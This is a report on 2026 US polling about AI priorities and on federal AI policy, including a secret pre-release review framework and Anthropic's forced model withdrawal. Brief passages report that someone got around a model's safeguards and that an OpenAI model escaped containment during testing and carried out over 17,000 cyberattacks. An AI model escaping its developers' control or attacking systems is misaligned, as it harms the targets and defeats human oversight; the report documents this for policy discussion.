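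Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The Measurement of Values in Surveys*, used a national survey in which some respondents rated the qualities they want in children, such as honesty and obedience, and others ranked them. Both formats put the qualities in much the same order for the sample as a whole, but they differed on which values the same person tended to hold together. In the rankings, people who valued obedience tended to put less weight on children thinking for themselves, a conflict that mostly didn't show up in the ratings.

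If the same is true of AI, asking people to rank AP-NORC's six goals would have produced roughly the same order as the ratings did. The ratings are a poorer guide to what any one person would give up.

Rankings have problems too, because moving one goal up always moves another down, which makes goals look opposed even when respondents see no conflict between them. Rankings also don't measure how much people care. Someone who thinks all six goals are vital and someone who has little interest in any of them could rank them identically, but they would rate them differently. Ratings are also easier to answer by telephone, because respondents don't have to keep six goals in mind. And they allow ties, which matters because someone who wants both human control and protection for workers may have no reason to prefer one.

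People can also differ in how readily they call things important. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. That might be because Democrats were unhappier with the state of the country. In the AP-NORC poll, however, Republicans gave higher ratings than Democrats to economic growth and competition with other countries, so those differences probably reflect real priorities. The party comparisons would be harder to trust if Democrats had rated every AI goal higher.

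### How many people want both control and innovation?

AP-NORC's totals show the range of how many adults could rate both of two priorities highly. The smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two shares minus 100%. About 80% of adults rate control highly and about 80% rate protecting workers highly, so at least about 60% rate both highly. About half rate innovation highly, so its overlap with control is at least about 30% (80 + 50 − 100). That overlap is at most about 50%, because it can't be bigger than the smaller group.

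The two extremes describe very different publics:

| Out of 100 adults | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Rate only control highly | 50 | 30 |
| Rate both highly | 30 | 50 |
| Rate only innovation highly | 20 | 0 |
| Rate neither highly | 0 | 20 |
| Would choose control if they had to | 50 to 80 | 30 to 100 |

The last row assumes that people who rate only one goal highly would choose that goal, while everyone else could choose either. With the smallest overlap, the result could be anything from a tie to an 80–20 win for control. With the largest overlap, it could be anything from a 70–30 loss for control to a unanimous win. All of these outcomes fit the published totals.

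AP-NORC could narrow the range by publishing how the same people answered both questions. Reporting "extremely" and "very" important separately would also help, since someone who calls control extremely important and innovation very important might keep control over innovation. But only a question that makes people choose between the two would show which they prefer.

### Do people choose safety over innovation?

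The priorities hold, usually by several to one. In *Trump and AI*, the survey of likely voters taken just over a week before AP-NORC's interviews, 76% prioritized safety over the alternative when it came to AI, 12% chose the alternative, and 11% were not sure. In May, Balara reported that 80% of registered voters thought AI regulation should put protecting the public interest first, while 19% chose promoting innovation.

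If about 50% of adults rate innovation highly but only 12% would put it ahead of safety, then at least 38% rate it highly but would not put it first. That is about three-quarters of those who rate it highly, or about 6 in 10 if the 12% is replaced with the 19% from the Fox News poll. The calculation mixes adults with voters, and safety is a broader idea than human control. Still, most people who want the government to promote innovation seem to put something else first.

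*Trump and AI* doesn't name a pollster, which makes it harder to judge. Its method closely resembles that of *New Polling* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). Both used web panels of likely voters, weighted by nearly the same traits, and took account of whether people passed attention checks. AIPI may therefore have run the survey, though other pollsters use similar methods. That would matter because AIPI wants more AI regulation.

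But the results don't seem to depend on the sponsor. In spring 2025, Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with keeping the US ahead in technology. It found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

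Gallup's question is a better test than the other two because it includes a drawback, slower development. "Safety" and "the public interest" are hard to oppose, and people can choose them without imagining any loss. But many people who already think AI is developing too fast would count slower development as a benefit. None of these questions mentioned that a rule might cost people a pay rise or delay a treatment that a relative needed.

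### How much does the alternative matter?

It can matter a great deal, even when the proposal stays the same. In June, the AI Policy Institute gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies. The results for AI companies put the policies in a clear order:

| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% | 13% |
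| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 20% |

Most voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to doing nothing, but they preferred standards to either. A pollster could therefore report that most voters want a ban, or that few do, by publishing only one of the last two results. The proposed ban would last only until research proved the new systems safe, which probably made it easier to accept.

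The wording also favored the standards. AIPI described them as guardrails that would stop people from making bioweapons with AI and stop AI from evading human control. It described leaving AI unregulated as holding only users responsible for illegal activity, which someone could reject without wanting a particular set of federal rules.

AIPI ran a similar test on data centers. Given a choice between banning data centers and allowing a local one with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data center. When the data center came with guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data center.

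When people were offered a more attractive alternative, support for banning local data centers fell by one-third, while support for banning more powerful AI fell by two-thirds. Opposition to data centers seems firmer, perhaps because people can picture the building and the electricity bill.

These comparisons are close to a survey experiment, but a real experiment would randomly assign each person to one version. People who see several versions may try to keep their answers consistent, or may react to what changed. AIPI also changed more than the cost of a ban. The guardrails for data centers included transparency rules and job protections such as retraining, so voters may have liked the package for reasons unrelated to safety.

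The same survey shows that agreeing with a statement is much easier than choosing a policy. AIPI found that 82% of voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it. That sounds much like the temporary ban, but only 21% preferred the ban to standards. At least 48% must have agreed with the statement and then chosen standards. These answers can be consistent, because the ban covered any system more powerful than today's, and standards could include proof of control. But someone who saw only the 82% figure might greatly overestimate support for a ban.

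### Does support for caution survive a mention of China?

Usually, but by less. The answers depend on what the question says the US would lose, and on what it would gain.

| Source | Date | Cautious answer | Competing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara | December 2025 | Develop AI carefully: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Napolitan News Service | March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk: 43% | Strict rules that might let China lead are the bigger risk: 33% |
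| Swartz | April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead: majority | No stricter rules: minority |

In September, Politico found people evenly split on whether to slow down AI development, and potentially fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity.

The April result comes from *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), which describes a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. It is the clearest evidence that a majority would accept losing the lead, because the question presented that loss as a consequence of stricter rules. Even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it.

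Change Research's March 2025 survey found that majorities of these voters also wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress. But a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if they made US companies less competitive. As with AP-NORC's ratings, people wanted both things, and a forced choice was needed to show which they wanted more.

Politico probably got an even split because it asked about slowing down, not about rules. A slowdown reduces speed by definition, but people can imagine rules that barely affect it, so Change Research's respondents may not have thought "potentially" losing the lead was very likely.

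Republicans seem to give more weight to beating China than to innovation. In the Fox News poll from May, 77% of Republicans put the public interest ahead of innovation. That same month, Politico reported a poll that asked people to choose between safety and beating China. Trump voters who identified with the MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, and 54% of his other voters chose safety. Trump voters and Republicans aren't quite the same group, and the questions differed in other ways, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

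Even so, few Republicans want no rules at all. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying this idea" that no regulation is best. AIPI's results support Ball, since 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation.

Which age group looks more cautious also depends on the alternative that voters are offered. In December, Fox News found voters under 30 more likely than those 65 and over to favor careful development over a race with countries like China. In May, it found that 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. Younger voters may worry less about China but get more out of new technology.

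An agreement with China might spare people the choice, because neither country would fall behind if both slowed down. But voters in the May poll were divided, with 51% wanting the US to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanting it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats preferred coordination, and a similar share of Republicans preferred independence.

### Would people choose human control or jobs?

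The two goals at the top of AP-NORC's list rarely conflict. A rule that requires a person to approve every firing serves both, and a slowdown in AI might too. A government with limited time and money could still have to decide which to work on first.

The closest evidence suggests that jobs would come first. When voters have to choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worries them more, they lean toward economic disruption, according to *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. The article doesn't give the size of the lead, so it could be small.

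Worry also differs from priority. A person might worry more about losing a job because it is more likely, but still want the government to deal first with a less likely but irreversible disaster. Economic disruption could also include problems other than job losses, such as a stock market crash or small companies losing business to large ones.

The foundation's article also argues that workers see the two problems as connected, because they want both control over what they do and a share of what they produce. If that is right, asking people to choose between control and jobs makes them separate two parts of the same concern, and a worker who resents software that sets their schedule could give either answer.

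### How much is AI on people's minds?

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, and AI is far less salient than the cost of living. Pollsters often measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem. Gallup (2026) lets people answer in their own words. Other pollsters provide a list, which should help a newer issue like AI by reminding people of it.

Few people choose AI even when it is on a list of issues in front of them. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave 1,004 likely voters a list of 16 issues. AI was the biggest issue for 2% and among the top two for 4%, compared with 29% and 45% for the cost of living. The share choosing AI as the biggest issue was essentially unchanged from 1% in June.

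The calls for a slowdown in September don't seem to have changed this much. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reported that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, although half of them said AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had spent money to defeat. The organization presumably wanted AI to rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

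In early October, just after AP-NORC's interviews, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years and had reached a new high in importance. Health care and the war with Iran also ranked near the top in Saad's report, just before the midterms.

People could sincerely tell AP-NORC that human control was extremely important even though AI isn't one of their main concerns. AP-NORC asked what the government should prioritize *in its approach to AI*, and someone can have firm views on that while worrying mostly about rent.

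### Can weakly held opinions influence politicians?

The priorities can hold, but not as reliably as the 8 in 10 figures might suggest. Politicians have less to fear from an opinion if voters may soon change it. According to Navigator Research, 42% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably in September. A month later, 46% viewed it favorably and 45% unfavorably. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the 4-point rise in favorable views could be due to chance, but the 6-point fall in unfavorable views probably isn't.

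Opinions about AI rules seem steadier than opinions about AI itself. Large majorities chose safeguards in both 2025 and 2026, in surveys by several pollsters who worded their questions differently. Someone who likes chatbots more than they did last month can still want the government to regulate the companies that make them.

Many voters also say they would take the issue into account. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But this question has the same weakness as a rating question, because a voter can prefer such a candidate, all else being equal, and still vote for an opponent who promises lower prices. After the election, only 1% said that AI had driven their vote.

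If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 2 points, which is enough to decide a close race. But to have this effect, people whose vote depends on AI policy would have to live where races are close and switch in the same direction.

An issue can rank low on a list of problems and still have political power. In the June poll for Puck, AI, taxes, race relations and climate change were each the biggest issue for 1% of voters, and abortion was for only 2%. Yet few politicians would feel free to ignore voters' views on abortion or taxes. Organizations track how politicians vote on those issues and tell their supporters, and most voters know where the parties stand. AI has begun to attract campaign groups, including Bores's, but voters don't yet see much difference between the parties on it.

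Politicians may also act on what they expect voters to care about later. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for views that have little effect until an event or an opponent stirs them up. A serious accident or a wave of layoffs could stir up opinion about AI. The fights over local data centers show how quickly this can happen once people have a specific project to oppose. In AIPI's June survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

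Until then, weakly held opinions probably do more to discourage unpopular actions than to make politicians pass new laws. An opponent can easily run an ad against a senator who voted to protect AI companies from lawsuits. It is much harder to attack a senator for letting a safety bill die in committee, because most voters will never hear about the bill.

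## How did federal policy compare with what people wanted?

Federal AI policy came closest to what the public wanted on innovation and competition with China, the two goals that ranked lowest in the AP-NORC poll. The Trump administration built its strategy around both. By the end of September 2026, it had also taken real but secretive steps to control the most powerful AI models. It had done much less for workers, and it was mostly trying to speed up construction of the data centers that many people wanted to limit.

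### How does the June order work?

The main federal action on controlling AI was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, after a scare about hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that in April the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair had called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting to warn them about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

Some officials had publicly compared their planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs. According to Tech Policy Press, a May draft dropped that idea but would still have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. On 21 May, Trump put off signing the order, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. The final order cut the period to 30 days.

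The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes a process with three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, leads the decision on which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The tests are classified.
2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
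3. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the general public could wait longer than a month.

Developers don't have to take part, and the order does not authorize any mandatory license. In a statement quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

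In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, points out that the framework could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem.

The framework is secret, so it is hard to tell whether any of this has happened. The administration finished it around the start of August and showed it to AI companies, but decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

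The government answered on 30 October by withholding every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long, and 28 of the records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access. The government said that releasing the records could seriously damage national security.

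### Why did Anthropic withdraw two models?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those living in the US. It told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each customer's nationality.

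The letter didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But the government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted in June, so outsiders couldn't check either account.

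The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to the Free Press Journal. Anthropic said that Commerce Department researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the withdrawal is harder to explain.

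### Is this a licensing system?

*The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system (Conner, 2026). Conner made the case in more detail in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

The argument is that the government now acts like a licensing agency. It sets the standards for new models, helps decide who gets them early and influences when the public gets them. No law requires companies to cooperate, but after what happened to Anthropic, they have good reason to treat the government's requests as orders.

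OpenAI's behavior supports this. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter, the company released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying it did so at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the voluntary program as an involuntary system of preapproval.

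The administration rejects this description. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. The export controls also may not have broken the June order's promise about licensing, because the promise covers only what that section of the order authorizes, and the Commerce Department was using a separate power.

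"De facto licensing" still seems a fair description of federal policy in June and July. It is harder to say whether it fits the fall, because outsiders can't see what the government asked of companies after July.

An ordinary licensing system would also have published standards and a way to appeal, so a company that lost its license could at least argue that it had met the standards. Federal agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and take comments before they adopt it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump's approach bypasses ordinary rulemaking and relies on broad presidential discretion instead.

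### Did any of this keep AI under human control?

How well federal policy matched what people wanted depends on what they meant. The framework does almost nothing for those who want a person to make the final decision about a job or a loan. The NSA's tests measure hacking ability, so the framework would not cover software that screens job applicants unless that software was also very good at hacking.

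The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The version Colorado passed in 2024 would have let people appeal some automated decisions to a human.

People who want to be able to stop a dangerous AI system got more of what they wanted. The Anthropic episode showed that the government can have a released model switched off within about a day, at least if the company cooperates. But cutting off customers wouldn't help much if the system had already escaped its developer's control.

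A review before release might also come too late. In July, an OpenAI model escaped containment during testing and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before sharing it with partners, but OpenAI was still testing this model when it carried out the attacks.

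One official text, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, directly calls for controllable AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The requirement does not cover everything that companies build or sell.

The record is mixed for people who want elected governments to set the rules. An elected president overruled a powerful company, and the government gained a say over early access, which AI companies used to decide alone. Someone who mainly wanted AI executives to have less power might be fairly satisfied with that. But Congress didn't vote on the framework and voters can't read it, so it would not satisfy someone who wanted public rules.

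### What did the government do for workers?

Federal policy mostly offered training and research. In April 2025, Trump signed an order on AI education that also told the Labor Department to expand apprenticeships related to AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, called for a research hub at the department to study AI's effects on jobs. It also called for using the department's existing money to rapidly retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI.

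Training was the most popular kind of help in CSAIP's survey, but it does not limit what employers can do. It does not require them to disclose when AI is behind a layoff or prevent them from using software to fire people.

The June 2026 order did even less. The only jobs it mentions are for cybersecurity specialists in the government.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department every quarter. A company could still blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway.

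The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a Democratic bill from 2025, would require developers to evaluate certain automated decision systems, including some that help decide who gets a job, for harm before anyone uses them. The Congressional Research Service still described it as proposed legislation in July 2026. In August, Conner was still urging Congress to address the public's concerns about losing jobs to AI.

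### What did it do about data centers?

On the environment, federal policy differed from public opinion. In July 2025, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centers, partly by shortening environmental reviews and opening federal land to developers. A year later, about 6 in 10 adults told AP-NORC and EPIC that they wanted to limit the number of new data centers.

In September, Trump called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026).

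The administration was closer to the public on electricity bills. In March 2026, several of the largest technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centers need. But most Democrats and most Republicans told pollsters that data centers should be required to pay for grid upgrades, and a pledge is much harder to enforce than a requirement.

States, including those with new Democratic governors, could still set their own limits on data centers. When Trump ordered his staff in December 2025 to draft a law overriding state AI rules, he told them to exempt most state rules on data center infrastructure.

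### Why did the administration want to move fast?

The government's main reasons for its policy were economic growth and competition with China. The June order begins with the claim that the US leads the world in AI because of its talented industry and because the government refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order's cybersecurity measures are meant to protect that lead as well as the country's computers.

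Trump particularly targeted state AI laws. In a post that Fox News quoted, he said investment in AI was helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, and that overregulation by the states threatened this growth. On 8 December 2025 he called for a single national rulebook, saying companies couldn't be expected to get 50 separate approvals, according to Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. Three days later he signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court.

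This argument has some merit, because fifty sets of rules would cost any developer money and would be harder for a small company to handle than for Google. But it supports replacing state laws with a federal one, and Congress hadn't written one. Until it does, defeating a state law in court removes rules without replacing them.

The China argument depends partly on how far ahead the US is. Trump said in January that the country was leading "by a lot". In *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, Tuquero (2026) found that experts put the lead in AI models at only a few months, though the US was much further ahead in chips.

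The experts' estimate is a stronger argument for speed than Trump's. A large lead would leave the US room for some delay, but if the lead is three months, holding back every new model for 30 days could use up a third of it, at least for the companies and agencies that would otherwise have had the model sooner.

Some critics say the administration's own controls are already helping China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on releasing and exporting US models could slow innovation and benefit Chinese rivals. In August, Senate Democrats similarly complained that the administration's unclear AI policy was pushing US companies toward cheaper Chinese AI, according to Gioino (2026).

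### Did Trump change his mind about AI's risks?

His tone changed several times, but he kept bringing up competition with China. On 29 July, after the OpenAI model's escape, he told a reporter, "We're looking at controls," but added that the US had to be careful not to restrict companies so much that it came second to China. By then, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks", Semafor reported.

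On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said he was himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). AP-NORC began its interviews ten days later and found that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

He sounded more concerned after the interviews. On 4 October, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

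The two November statements are easier to reconcile if "guardrails" means stepping in when a particular model looks dangerous and "robust regulation" means binding rules for all companies. The administration had been stepping in case by case and avoiding general rules since June, when Axios' *AI+ Government* called these interventions a "shadow AI policy". He may also just have been speaking to different audiences.

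The change in tone did less for the public's priorities than new rules would have. A task force could lead to such rules, but announcing one doesn't require AI companies to do anything.

### What did Democrats and dissenting Republicans want instead?

Several proposals went further than the administration, and some had supporters in both parties.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
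| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Require federal testing of the most advanced AI before release | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make large companies report layoffs caused by AI | Introduced November 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | Require evaluation of certain AI systems before use | Introduced 2025 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Set up transparency rules and security testing for the most advanced models | Discussion draft, 2026 |

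Hawley introduced the first of these with Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. Unlike the June order, it would make testing compulsory. It comes closest to what the 8 in 10 adults might expect if they were thinking of AI that people can't stop.

Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic, while objecting to the June directive, similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a law would keep the power that the administration used in June but require a president to justify using it.

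But Democrats don't all want the same thing. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, attacked the administration's "unfocused, ad hoc approach" as a risk to US competitiveness. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, has called for a halt to new data centers. Gillibrand's position could appeal to voters who care most about China, and Sanders's to those who care most about their local water supply.

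Some Republicans want more rules than Trump does. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1, with almost every Republican in favor, to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has sought limits on data centers. Raw Story reported that many prominent Trump supporters were also unhappy with his plan for a single national rulebook.

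Others on the right think the administration interferes too much. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said in June that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic", according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He worried that the government could use its power over AI against companies it dislikes. So even people who rate human control highly do not necessarily want more control over AI companies, since they may also care who has that control and whether anyone can check how it is used.

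### Should policy follow the public's priorities?

The case for following public opinion here is fairly strong. Large majorities of both parties want AI kept under human control and workers protected, and several pollsters have found similar views with different questions. These views are also judgments about what matters, which voters are entitled to make without being experts, and voters will live with the results if the government gets it wrong.

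Ignoring what people want could also make AI policy harder to carry out. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. They also argued that more public discussion would help the US keep its lead over China.

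One reply is that people rated the goals without being told the drawbacks of any of them, and support for caution tends to be weaker when a question mentions losing to China. The public also hasn't seen the NSA's test results or US intelligence on China's AI. An official who has seen them might have good reason to think a delay would be more dangerous than most voters realize.

This argument is stronger for methods than for goals. The public doesn't need secret intelligence to decide that people should be able to stop an AI system, but it might need it to judge whether a 30-day review is too long.

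The government has also made it harder for the public to weigh the costs by withholding the framework, so it can't reasonably complain that voters haven't considered the details. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing the exact tests could help a developer pass them or show an enemy what US models can do. But the June order requires only the testing process to be classified. The government could probably publish what companies have to do, and who decides, without revealing the tests.

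The China argument also explains only part of the mismatch. It is a serious reason not to delay new models for long, and perhaps a reason to build data centers quickly. It is much less clear how China would gain if US companies had to report layoffs caused by AI, or if rejected job applicants could ask a person to review the decision.
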